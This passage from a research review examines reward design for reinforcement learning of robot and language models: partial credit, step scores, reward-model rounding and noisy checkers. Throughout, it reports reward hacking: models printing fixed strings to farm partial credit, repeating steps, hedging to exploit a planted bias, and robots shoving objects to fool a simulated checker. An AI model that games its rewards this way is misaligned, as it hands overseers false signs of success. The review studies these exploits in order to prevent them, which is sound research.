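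Random scores reduce the training needed on the can task by a surprisingly large amount. Deng and colleagues suggest that the random score lets groups in which every attempt failed contribute to training, and that GRPO's clipping then favours actions the model was already likely to take. Shao and colleagues explained the effect of random rewards the same way, but that explanation is disputed. Random scores also break every tie, so the trainer discards nothing and makes more updates from the same number of attempts, which alone might speed up early learning.

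The comparison somewhat favours the quality score, because the savings in this table are based on a "calibrated" success rate, which gives less credit to successes with more unwanted contacts. This gives a method trained to avoid hard contact an advantage over one trained with random scores. Even so, random scores failed on the pot-lifting task at every weight, which is evidence against any general claim that fresh noise speeds up learning. It doesn't refute dithering for language models, since the tasks, the noise and the way of computing advantages all differ.

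The paper and its appendices don't give a shove rate for the random score, so we can't tell from this experiment whether fresh noise makes cheating more common. The only evidence is indirect: when the random-score runs matched the baseline on the can task, their contact quality was 0 to 1 points better than the baseline's. A large increase in forceful shoves would probably have lowered contact quality, but an increase of a percentage point or two could go unnoticed.

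### The test on a real robot

Deng and colleagues then ran three trained models on a physical robot arm, 25 times each, without further training. For each method, they took the checkpoints with a simulated success rate of about 65% and chose the one that shoved the pot most in simulation. They always placed the can to the left of the pot, where the shortcut tends to arise. There, the model sometimes reuses a right-arm movement and hits the pot on the way to the can. The simulated pot then slides unrealistically far, which can satisfy the checker, while the real pot barely moves.

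This was a stress test, so its shove rates don't estimate how often a typical model would cheat. The difference between RL-ZVP and Prism-GRPO, five shoves to none, is suggestive, since a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 20. Pass/fail GRPO and Prism-GRPO differed by only one shove, which isn't evidence of a real difference by itself. Deng and colleagues also call the difference in clean successes between these two methods inconclusive. The highest rate of clean success on the real robot was 24% of trials.

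### RL-ZVP in language models

RL-ZVP seems to speed up language models' learning very little. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) added it to a GRPO pipeline for two small Qwen models and tested them on text, images and video. All six scores rose, but only by 0.1 to 0.3 points. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) trained models on same-outcome groups alone and found that its own method beat RL-ZVP by 3.2% on average. Both papers propose competing methods, so they may have tuned RL-ZVP less carefully than their own. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) trained a much larger model and used RL-ZVP only for the roughly 5% of groups that still tied after other measures.

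### Credit for near misses

Partial credit for a language model's answer has to come from something other than contact forces, such as how close the answer is to a known solution. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of partial credit on two small tasks where they could measure the starting success rate precisely.

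In one task, the model had to produce a particular movie quote of 68 characters. The pass/fail version paid for the exact quote, with a deduction for extra text. The graded version used edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the model's text into the quote. With D for this distance and n for the length of the longer text, the reward is

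$$r = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{D}{n}\right)$$

The other task, a competition problem from AIME 2025, was to count the integer pairs (x, y) between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. A 32-billion-parameter model graded each solution on five milestones, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. The correct answer, 117, received a reward of 1. The answer 118, which counts the pair (0, 0) twice, received 0.6.

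| Task and model | Before training | Pass/fail reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Quote, Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Quote, Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Quote, Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.92% | 10.2% | 92.2% |

Partial credit helped most when success was rare but possible. Qwen2-7B didn't need it, and Qwen3-8B learned nothing with either reward. Under the pass/fail reward, Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.48% to 10%, so it was learning slowly and might have continued with more training. The results therefore support a weaker claim than Clay and colleagues' conclusion that pass/fail rewards cannot teach behaviours with very low starting probabilities and that dense, accurate rewards can.

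The AIME result is the largest gain from partial credit in any of these experiments, but it depends on unusually good information about the problem. The researchers worked out the solution, wrote milestones for this one problem and identified its most likely wrong answer. A trainer with thousands of problems would need to automate these steps, and any mistakes in the milestones would become persistent errors in the reward.

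Both graded rewards also gave credit for behaviour that fell short of the task. A quote with one wrong character scores 0.985, so getting it exactly right adds little. When Clay and colleagues first trained Qwen3-1.7B on the quote and then applied reinforcement learning, the model produced fewer exact matches with the edit-distance reward than with the pass/fail one.

The reward for the AIME problem was designed to guard against exploits. Later milestones earn more points, so a model gains by continuing instead of stopping after the easy steps. A solution that goes in circles loses 0.3 points, because models trained on such rewards often "farm" points by repeating early steps. A solution with no final answer loses 0.5.

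Even with these precautions, one model earned partial credit without ever solving the problem. Clay and colleagues had first trained this copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to avoid the correct answer. Under the graded reward, its average score rose to about 0.6. They interpret the rise as the model relearning the intermediate steps. But the answer 118 also earns exactly 0.6, so the model may have settled on that answer. Counting its final answers would distinguish the two explanations. If every answer in a group earns 0.6, training stalls again.

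### Step scores

Besides using hand-written milestones, researchers can score the steps of a solution by sampling continuations to estimate each step's value. This failed on Prakash and Buvanesh's hard graph task, even when the continuations came from stronger models that could solve about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the stronger models were too different from the model in training, so steps that helped them didn't help it.

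Step scores did help on an easier version of the task, with three short branches, where the untrained model already succeeded about 20% of the time. VinePPO, which samples the continuations from the model being trained, needed fewer training steps than Dr. GRPO. But each step took roughly five times as long, so VinePPO saved time only if it needed less than about a fifth as many steps.

A trained network can score steps without sampling continuations, but it is easier to exploit. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) reports that with two such networks, the reward rose quickly while the answers became repetitive and accuracy fell. To prevent this, the paper ties each step's score more closely to the final outcome, and its model resisted this exploit.

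*Stop Summation* (2025) describes other exploits that occur when an answer's credit is the sum of its step scores. In one case, the network scored steps that discussed the problem higher than steps that tried to solve it, so the model learned to discuss problems without solving them. In another, an unsuitable baseline penalised answers with many steps, so the model learned to write its whole answer as a single step. One training run collapsed at training step 365. The paper proposes crediting an answer with its lowest step score instead of the sum, so that a model can't make up for a bad step by adding good ones.

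### A language model's judgement as extra reward

In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) give partial credit for the quality of the whole solution. A language model grades each answer on a 20-level scale, and they use the probability-weighted average of all the grades rather than the single most likely one. This score is continuous, so two answers almost never tie.

Breaking ties does not guarantee the right order. In one example, Kwok and colleagues compared a correct and an incorrect solution to a database task 100 times. An ordinary judge with five grades gave the correct one a higher score 12 times and tied them the other 88 times. The continuous score with 20 levels rated the correct one higher 77 times and the incorrect one higher 23 times. As a training reward, it would distinguish between the solutions far more often, but would sometimes reward the incorrect one more.

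One study added graded scores to pass/fail rewards when training a robot model and a language model. On a simulated task with a ketchup bottle, the robot model needed about 1.8 times as many steps to reach a given success rate without the score as with it. Its final success rate was 0.76 with the score and 0.69 without. For Qwen3-8B on MATH, the score improved efficiency by a factor of only about 1.1. The robot results are averages of five runs, and the MATH results are averages of three.

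The comparison on MATH counts training steps but not the computation used for grading. The score comes from a tournament among the answers in each group. With eight answers, two of which serve as reference points for the others, the tournament takes 21 comparisons. If each one requires a large model, grading could easily offset the saving of about 10% in training steps. In Prism-GRPO, by contrast, quality scores from simulator data added 0.04% to training time, and those from a vision-language model added 4.8%.

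Kwok and colleagues report no exploit, but their robot reward seems exploitable. It adds the progress score at every step, whereas potential-based shaping adds only the change in the score. A robot that stopped just short of finishing could keep collecting a high score. The robot's higher success rate suggests this didn't become a problem on the ketchup task. In the mathematics experiment, a wrong answer with persuasive reasoning could earn more than one with poor reasoning. Accuracy alone wouldn't show whether the model had learned to write persuasively.

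### The share of tests passed

In programming, the tests already provide partial credit without a judge. Li and colleagues found that this partial credit gave a short-lived early lead under GRPO and a much smaller one under RLOO. They suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation may have amplified the partial credit while complete solutions were scarce.

Partial credit didn't improve the final results with other models either. Qwen3-4B passed every test in 44.2% of attempts with partial credit and in 46.4% with the pass/fail reward. In all four combinations of model and algorithm, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed was 1.7 to 2.3 percentage points higher with the pass/fail reward. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help, and neither did switching to the pass/fail reward after a third of the training.

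In 77.5% of the groups with any signal, the answers had at least three different scores, so a lack of distinct scores wasn't the problem. Li and colleagues therefore tested whether the updates made correct solutions more likely, using 392 problems for which no answer in the group passed every test. They found a correct solution to each problem with a stronger model, then made one small update from the partial scores. On average, the update made almost no difference to the probability of the correct solution.

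In one problem, a program must replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others, modulo 12,345. One program multiplied all the numbers together and divided by each in turn. It passed 84% of the tests, then ran out of time because the product became enormous. Another program used a better method but had a bug, so it scored lower. Partial credit therefore reinforced the first program and discouraged the second, though the second was closer to a solution.

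A language model sorted the failed programs into those that needed small repairs and those with the wrong approach. In 57.4% of the 392 problems, training would have reinforced at least one program with the wrong approach while discouraging one that was easy to repair. The percentage is approximate because it depends on the model's judgement, but it is consistent with the finding that the updates produced almost no improvement.

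Some of these programs are mild exploits. Li and colleagues found programs that relied on brute force or were fitted to the particular tests, and partial credit rewarded both kinds. The pass/fail reward gives such programs nothing unless they pass every test.

### Models that print "0"

The clearest case of models farming partial credit is in *Agnostics*, where they wrote programs that printed fixed strings to get the 0.2 reward for running without a crash. The models often described such a program as a "draft". During training, reward from partial credit rose faster than reward from full solutions. Two Qwen3-4B models trained with partial credit to write Lua, a less common programming language, solved 13.33% and 15.62% of the held-out problems, compared with 24.76% for a model trained on the pass/fail reward.

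On a second benchmark, the two models scored 18.57% and 20.16%, while the pass/fail model scored 23.00%. That gap is less certain because two other pass/fail runs in *Agnostics* scored 19.87% and 21.58%.

A short calculation shows when farming pays. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds with probability p and crashes with probability c. Its average reward is

$$p + 0.2\,(1 - p - c) = 0.2 + 0.8p - 0.2c$$

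Printing "0" always earns 0.2, so honest attempts earn more on average only if the success rate is greater than a quarter of the crash rate. A model whose programs crash half the time would need a success rate above 12.5%. Printing "0" therefore has the largest advantage on hard problems, where partial credit is supposed to help. GRPO strengthens the incentive to print "0" when no answer in a group succeeds, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

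*SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives more partial credit for Python programs. Valid syntax earns 0.2, running without an error raises the reward to 0.4, and printing anything raises it to 0.6. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. Suppose an honest program passes every test with probability p, crashes despite valid syntax with probability c, and otherwise prints output that fails every test. Its average reward is 0.6 + 0.4p − 0.4c. A program that just prints a fixed string earns 0.6 even if it fails every test, so it does better than the honest program whenever c is greater than p. Partial passes would raise the honest program's average somewhat, but the scheme leaves more room for earning reward without solving the task than the one that failed in *Agnostics*.

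One way to prevent farming is to give the graded score only when the final answer is correct. *H²R* (2026) does this for the quality of mathematical reasoning, because a model could otherwise copy the conclusion it was asked to prove and pad it with invalid steps. Without the restriction, 34.2% of wrong answers received high reasoning scores. Accuracy was 45.65% with the full restriction, 41.30% with a partial one and 39.13% with none. These percentages match 21, 19 and 18 correct answers out of 46, so the full restriction's advantage may be only two or three questions.

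Under this restriction, every wrong answer gets a reward of 0 again, so a group with no correct answer provides no training signal, however much the reasoning in it varies. The graded score can still separate one correct answer from another, but it can't help a model find its first correct answer to a hard problem.

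## Experiments with learned continuous scores and with rounding them

A reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, so training against one seldom produces a same-outcome group. But a language model trained long enough against a reward model tends to get worse. Gao and colleagues measured this decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained other reward models on its preferences, and then optimised language models against these imperfect copies. The copies' scores kept rising after the gold score had begun to fall, which they called overoptimization.

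For reinforcement learning, their formula for the gain in gold score is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at d = e^(α/β), where d is about 2.7 times as large.

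*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. According to *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, one reason for the decline is that reward models that perform alike on familiar text can give very different scores to the text the trained model later writes.

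More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat training as choosing among answers whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons in the training data and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that the gain in true reward cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

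where p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and even the best of n normal draws beats the average by only about σ√(2 log n). With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this ceiling by less than 40%. A law of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons. It implies that a trainer should let the model drift further only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data.

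### Equal answers, unequal scores

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discretizing Reward Models* that many of the fine distinctions a reward model makes are meaningless and that training does better without them. All the work described above treats fine distinctions as imperfect but useful.

One example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several equally correct answers. The public reward model Skywork V1 gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, who won nothing that year, got −18.8. If a group of four answers named Djokovic, Farah, Sock and the women's doubles winner Barbora Strýcová (−1.7), GRPO would give Farah an advantage of −1.03 and Sock −0.97, so training would discourage Farah, a correct answer, slightly more than Sock, a wrong one.

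Viswanathan and colleagues measure two properties of a reward r. Let u be an answer's true worth and ε a tolerance below which a difference in score counts as a tie. Discriminative ability is the chance that the better of two answers scores clearly higher:

$$D(\varepsilon) = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \varepsilon \;\big|\; u(a) > u(b)\big)$$

Specificity is the chance that two equally good answers get practically the same score:

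$$S(\varepsilon) = P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \varepsilon \;\big|\; u(a) = u(b)\big)$$

They use "oversensitivity" to mean a lack of specificity. Among eight answers to the Wimbledon question, six of them correct, Skywork V1 separated 10 of the 12 pairs with one right and one wrong answer, but tied only 4 of the 16 pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong.

### A perfect ranking can still mislead

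A reward model can be oversensitive even if it never ranks a worse answer above a better one. Viswanathan and colleagues assume that true worth comes in whole-number levels and that the score is

$$r(y) = s\,u(y) + d + \eta(y), \qquad |\eta(y)| < s/2$$

Here s is the gap in score between neighbouring levels, d is a constant, and η is an error that depends on the answer, for instance on its tone. Take s = 1, d = 0 and two levels, wrong and right. Wrong answers then score between −0.5 and 0.5, and right answers between 0.5 and 1.5. The bands don't overlap, so every right answer ranks above every wrong one. But scores within a band can differ by almost a full point, and because η is fixed for each answer, a model can learn to gain that difference without being right more often.

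The highest-scoring answer is still a right one, so a model that maximised this reward would end up correct. Before it reaches that point, though, it may learn to exploit the reward's error if that is easier than learning the task. A policy that is always right but has the least favoured tone earns about 0.5, less than the roughly 0.6 earned by a policy that is right only 10% of the time but has the most favoured tone. The reward is therefore hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, even though its ranking of answers is perfect.

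Rounding can remove the error. If the trainer rounds each score to 0 or 1 at a threshold midway between the two levels, every right answer gets 1 and every wrong answer gets 0. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that the average of discriminative ability and specificity then reaches its maximum of 1. For the raw score, the average is at most 5/6 at any tolerance if the error is spread evenly.

The average of discriminative ability and specificity is a questionable measure of how well a reward trains a model. At zero tolerance, the raw score has a discriminative ability of 1 and a specificity of 0. A reward that gives every answer the same score has a discriminative ability of 0 and a specificity of 1, so it has the same average, but a model can learn nothing from it.

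The theorem also assumes that worth has only two levels, that the error is equally large at both, and that the trainer knows where to put the threshold. If worth varied continuously, no two answers would be equal and rounding could only lose information. If errors follow a normal distribution, the scores of right and wrong answers overlap, and rounding loses some learning signal but also produces fewer wrong rankings. Suppose the average scores of right and wrong answers lie three standard deviations apart. The raw score then ranks a right answer above a wrong one 98.3% of the time and below it 1.7% of the time. After rounding at the midpoint, the right answer ranks higher 87.1% of the time and lower 0.4% of the time, and the two tie in the other 12.5%.

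### How reward clustering works

In practice nobody knows the right threshold. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate it separately for every group of answers with a procedure they call reward clustering:

1. Score each answer with the reward model.
2. Score it four more times with dropout, switching off a random 2% of the network each time. The spread of these scores gives a standard deviation for the answer.
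3. For each pair of answers, treat the two scores as normal distributions and calculate the probability that they differ by less than a chosen amount Δ.
4. Merge answers into clusters, starting with the most similar, as long as every pair within a cluster has a probability above a second chosen value, p*.
5. Order the clusters by average score and give every answer in a cluster the cluster's rank as its reward.

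GRPO then computes advantages from the ranks. Viswanathan and colleagues chose Δ and p* for each reward model using 13 handwritten prompts. For Skywork V1, they set Δ to 10 and p* to 0.8. If the dropout spread is small, these settings put Djokovic, Strýcová and her doubles partner Hsieh Su-wei (−8.2) in one cluster, and Farah and his partner Juan Sebastián Cabal (−15.4) in another with the two wrong answers. Rounding gives Sock and Farah the same rank, so training no longer favours Sock, but it doesn't favour Farah either. Rounding also brings back same-outcome groups, which give no training signal, when all the answers land in one cluster.

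In step 3, greater uncertainty can only prevent two answers from being tied, although one might expect it to make ties more likely. If their scores are less than Δ apart, more uncertainty lowers the probability that they are close. If the scores are further apart, that probability never exceeds one half, which is below every p* in the experiments. Which answers are tied probably depends mostly on the fixed width Δ. Changing the number of dropout samples from 3 to 12 made almost no difference.

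The "Ties" part of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, contains prompts with several acceptable answers. Viswanathan and colleagues used it to measure four public reward models at a tolerance of 10% of the spread in scores:

| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw | Discriminative ability, rounded | Specificity, raw | Specificity, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 42.4% | 52.5% |
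| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 96.0% | 45.2% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 82.6% | 41.4% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 85.4% | 35.4% | 56.0% |

The raw models are oversensitive by this measure. Rounding helped least with the two Skywork models, and it lowered GRM's discriminative ability by 14 points. It also lowered GRM's accuracy from 83.3% to 35.3% on the benchmark's own measure, which requires every good answer to outscore every bad one. Averaging the dropout scores without rounding didn't improve specificity for any of the four models. This is consistent with the errors being fixed, since averaging removes only fresh noise.

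### A planted preference for hedging

To see whether training exploits such errors, Viswanathan and colleagues built reward models with a known flaw. They sampled answers to prompts with checkable instructions and sorted them by whether they followed the instructions and whether they hedged with words like "possibly" and "maybe". Most of the preference pairs favoured an answer that followed the instructions over one that did not. The rest favoured a hedged answer over an equally correct unhedged one, and made up 10% of the pairs for one reward model and 20% for another. The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against each reward model, with three runs per setting.

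With raw scores, the models first improved at following instructions, then got worse. The decline was mild under the 90–10 reward. Under the 80–20 reward, the model hedged more and more at the expense of the task. When asked a riddle whose answer is a casino, it named the casino at step 32 with one "possibly", but by step 112 it was repeating "possibly" throughout its answer. With rounded scores, the model hedged a little and kept its ability to follow instructions. It gave the same plain answer to the riddle at steps 64 and 112.

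Clipping the most extreme 20% of scores worked well under the 90–10 reward but very badly under the 80–20 reward. Clipping may remove more of the task reward than the hedging reward, because the task accounts for the larger differences.

This is good evidence that a model can learn to exploit small, consistent differences in a continuous score, and that rounding can prevent it. But the experiment matches the theory's assumption that the flaw is small compared with the real signal. A preference for hedging worth more than Δ would still affect the rounded scores. In a related testbed, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) adds known biases to a language-model judge to identify when hacking begins.

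### Training with four public reward models

Viswanathan and colleagues then trained the same Llama model on 60,000 prompts against each of the four public reward models, using either raw or rounded scores. They used GRPO with eight answers per group, either a low or a high penalty for drifting from the starting model, and three runs per setting. They tested the trained models on school mathematics, competition mathematics and instruction following, which gave 24 comparisons between raw and rounded scores. Rounding did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of them. They count the other 14 as ties and report no case in which rounding did significantly worse.

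The results on MATH for three of the reward models show how much the word "tie" can cover. The untrained model scores 47.2%.

| Reward model | Drift penalty | Raw scores | Rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | low | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 |
| Skywork V1 | high | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | low | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 |
| Skywork V2 | high | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | low | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 |
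| GRM | high | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |

With Skywork V2 and the high penalty, rounding lowered the average by 18 points. This counts as a tie only because the rounded runs varied so much. The figures are consistent with two runs near 50% and one near 1%, and Viswanathan and colleagues confirm that one run collapsed, with the model answering the worked examples in its prompt instead of the question. They report the same failure in runs with raw scores, so rounding may not have caused it. Three runs are too few to show how often it happens.

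With the low penalty, Skywork V2 lost 2.3 points. This loss is larger than either standard deviation, but it also counts as a tie because the two ranges overlap, while the paper's table marks Skywork V1's gain of 0.7 points as an improvement. The same rule applies to gains and losses, but it is most likely to produce a tie when results vary widely, as they do when a method occasionally fails badly, so "no regressions" is too strong a summary.

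The 24 comparisons are also not independent, because they come from eight pairs of settings, each tested on three benchmarks. Rounding still seems to help overall, since ten comparisons show a clear gain and none shows a clear loss.

The largest gain from rounding in the table, 6.4 points with GRM, came where training on raw scores had lowered the model's score. The model still finished below its untrained score, so rounding reduced the loss but didn't improve the model's mathematics. Keeping the raw scores and raising the drift penalty helped more, adding 9 points.

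Rounding lowered the training speed from 64.3 to 55.8 prompts per minute, which makes a run about 15% longer. Viswanathan and colleagues concede that rounding may also slow learning and so reduce a model's peak ability. They didn't measure how many steps each version needed to reach a given score, and they didn't compare either version with a pass/fail checker, which was available for the mathematics problems. The experiments show that rounding can make a learned score harder to exploit, but not whether a model learns faster from the rounded score than from an ordinary pass/fail reward.

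### Does the source of the variance matter?

Razin and colleagues proved that a reward with too little variance makes learning slow, however accurate it is. Viswanathan and colleagues reply that only variance between answers of different worth helps, and that variance between equally good answers does harm. The total variance splits into these two parts, much as it does with partial credit:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid u]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(r \mid u)\big]$$

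The first term comes from differences between levels of worth and the second from differences within a level. In the example with two bands, if p is the success rate and scores are spread evenly within each band, the first term is p(1 − p) and the second is 1/12. The second term is meaningless variance, and it makes up a quarter of the total when the model succeeds half the time and 89% when it succeeds 1% of the time. A continuous score therefore supplies the most variance that a pass/fail reward lacks on the hardest prompts, but most of that variance is worthless.

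Perfect rounding on such prompts would cut the variance from 0.093 to 0.0099. If all training prompts were like this, Razin and colleagues' lower bound on the training time would roughly double. Progress on the task wouldn't necessarily take twice as long, because the variance that rounding removes didn't come from scoring right answers above wrong ones.

The two positions overlap. Razin and colleagues don't claim that high variance is enough, since their highest-variance public reward model was too inaccurate to be the best one for training. They also found that training with accurate reward models usually reaches a given true reward with less drift from the starting model. Their formal definition of accuracy includes specificity, because it counts scoring two equally good responses differently as an error. Both groups reject the usual benchmarks, which measure only correct ranking, as a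 guide to which reward model will work well in training.

The two groups' experiments differ more than their theories. Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM's continuous score as the true reward, so almost no two answers counted as equally good and oversensitivity couldn't show up. Viswanathan and colleagues found ArmoRM to be the least specific of their four reward models. Some of what counted as real improvement in the first study would be meaningless variation in the second. Neither group ran the most direct test, which would compare rewards with equal total variance from different sources.

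A later paper co-written by Razin, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), moves towards the view that the source matters. It shows that answers of middling quality can trap a model. In the simplest case it studies, training raises an answer's internal score at a rate equal to the answer's current probability times its advantage (its reward minus the policy's average reward). Suppose a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.5 and a probability of 20%, the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, and all others have a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.11, so the mediocre answer's score rises at a rate of 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.078 and the best answer's at 0.01 × 0.89 = 0.0089. If the mediocre answer's reward were wrongly set to 0, the best answer's score would rise slightly faster and the mediocre answer's score would fall.

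Such an error can make learning faster than it would be with the true reward. Giving mediocre answers the same score as bad ones may therefore help, while giving them the same score as the best ones leaves no reward for improving on them. Shang and colleagues similarly conclude that partial credit can do harm if the starting model is much more likely to produce partly correct answers than fully correct ones. Their proofs assume exact gradients, a single prompt and a simplified model, though they also report supporting experiments with language models.

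### Bounded rewards

Rounding isn't the only way to limit what a model can gain from a continuous score. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, subtract the score of a reference answer and pass the result through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that levels off at 0 and 1:

$$r_{\text{bounded}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

An answer as good as the reference gets a reward of 0.5. The curve is steepest there, so early improvements raise the reward a lot, while a very high score gets hardly more reward than a high one.

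The experiments trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model with Proximal Policy Optimization and compared it with the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general requests judged by a language model. After training on the raw score, the model won only 0.1% of comparisons, adjusted for length. It won 70.8% with the bounded score, 67.0% with scores rescaled to the range between the lowest and highest so far, and 0% with scores clipped to within one standard deviation of the mean.

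When Fu and colleagues imposed lower ceilings on the raw reward, the trained models scored lower on the reward model but won more comparisons, so judging training by measured reward would have favored the worse models. Limiting rewards need not slow early learning, but the shape of the limiting function matters. A function that started flat gave lower win rates early on, and hacking still followed later.

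The benefit was smaller under GRPO. Fu and colleagues suggest that bounded rewards mainly stabilise the second network in Proximal Policy Optimization, which GRPO doesn't have. GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably also contributes, because it enlarges the small differences that remain when bounded rewards level off. For example, three answers that beat the reference by 5, 6 and 7 points get bounded rewards of 0.993, 0.998 and 0.999, but GRPO turns these into advantages of −1.37, +0.36 and +1.00.

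### Discounting uncertain scores

Another approach is to trust a score less when several reward models disagree about it. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three common ways to combine their scores: take the mean, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. If three models score one answer 5, 5 and 5 and another 2, 4 and 9, the means are equal, but the first answer scores higher under the other two methods.

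In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) reduces rewards based on disagreement among several value-estimating networks and among simulated human raters. The method cut hacking incidents by up to 93.6% and, according to Singha, performed competitively when the reward was sound. The experiments used small grid worlds and simulated robots, not language models, and the method requires training several networks instead of one.

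It also assumes that the networks disagree when they are wrong. If they all learned from the same 80–20 mixture of preferences, they would probably all score hedging highly, and the discount would not correct the mistake. Discounting could also slow learning, because a model's first correct answer to a hard problem may look unfamiliar and so receive an uncertain score.

### Rubrics that change during training

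A rubric is a list of criteria that a language-model judge uses to score an answer, usually for tasks without a known solution. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) found that training with a fixed rubric leads to the usual divergence between the score and the quality of the answers. When they trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to write fiction, the rubric score rose almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against its untrained version fluctuated without consistent improvement.

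In their alternative, a frozen copy of the starting model compares every pair of answers in a group on one criterion, and an answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Every 100 steps, the trainer adds a new criterion, which receives half the total weight. Averaged over five runs, the win rate reached about 75% by step 1,300, while training on a fixed rubric levelled off at 55% to 65%. Human readers preferred the trained model to the original 70.5% of the time. On another writing benchmark, which gives absolute scores instead of comparing pairs, the method scored only slightly higher than the fixed rubric (80.9 versus 80.3).

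This reward is oversensitive by Viswanathan and colleagues' standard, since the judge must pick a winner even between equally good stories. It may still resist hacking because no single criterion stays dominant for long. Judging a group of eight answers takes 28 comparisons per criterion, or 140 for five criteria, whereas a fixed rubric needs only eight scores. The method also takes over a thousand training steps to reach its best results, though it keeps improving where the fixed rubric stalls.

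*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a method that needs less compute. It leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step and scores all answers to a prompt on what remains. This is meant to stop a model from relying on a template, such as a tidy bulleted summary that satisfies "well-organized" whatever the content. The averaging argument about fresh noise gives some reason to doubt that it will. If the criteria simply add up and each is equally likely to be left out, using the template still brings the same share of the reward on average, so any protection must come from how the random omissions affect individual updates.

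## Theory and experiments on checkers that make mistakes

Every practical checker makes some mistakes. A test suite may miss a case, and an answer-matching rule may reject a correct fraction because it is written in an unusual form. The effect on training depends on whether the mistakes are random, favouring no particular kind of wrong answer, or repeatable, with the checker making the same error each time. Egashira and colleagues found that moderate random mistakes mostly delayed learning, while repeatable ones could destroy it. Separate theories now cover the two cases.

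### Random mistakes and the number J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether random mistakes change only how fast a model learns or also where it ends up. Let δ₊ be the chance that the checker passes a wrong answer and δ₋ the chance that it fails a correct one. Their theory depends mainly on

$$J = 1 - \delta_+ - \delta_-$$

A correct answer earns an average reward of 1 − δ₋ and a wrong one earns δ₊, so a correct answer earns J more on average. A perfect checker has J = 1. When J = 0, the checker passes correct and wrong answers equally often, and when J is negative, it passes wrong answers more often.

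GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation σ, which turns the lead into an advantage of J/σ. If b is the probability that the model answers a prompt wrongly and η is the learning rate, b changes over training time t as

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(b)}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

The factor b(1 − b) appears twice because softmax slows change near certainty at two stages, once in the gradient and once in converting the new parameters into probabilities. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out. If it is below zero, they take over. The size of J affects only the speed, which is the "rate, not fate" of the theory. (A model that never answers correctly stays at b = 1 whatever J is.)

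Suppose a checker passes 20% of wrong answers and fails 10% of correct ones, so that J = 0.7. Rad and colleagues summarise the cost of mistakes as a factor of 1/J in training time, here about 1.4. That leaves out the change in σ, which matters a great deal on hard prompts:

| Share of correct answers | σ with a perfect checker | σ with mistakes | Learning speed compared with a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|
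| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 70% |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.44 | 47% |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.41 | 17% |

Random mistakes therefore remove much of the extra weight GRPO gives to rare successes. In the last row, about 96% of the answers the checker passes are wrong. The model still improves, because any particular wrong answer passes less often than a correct one.

### The coding experiment

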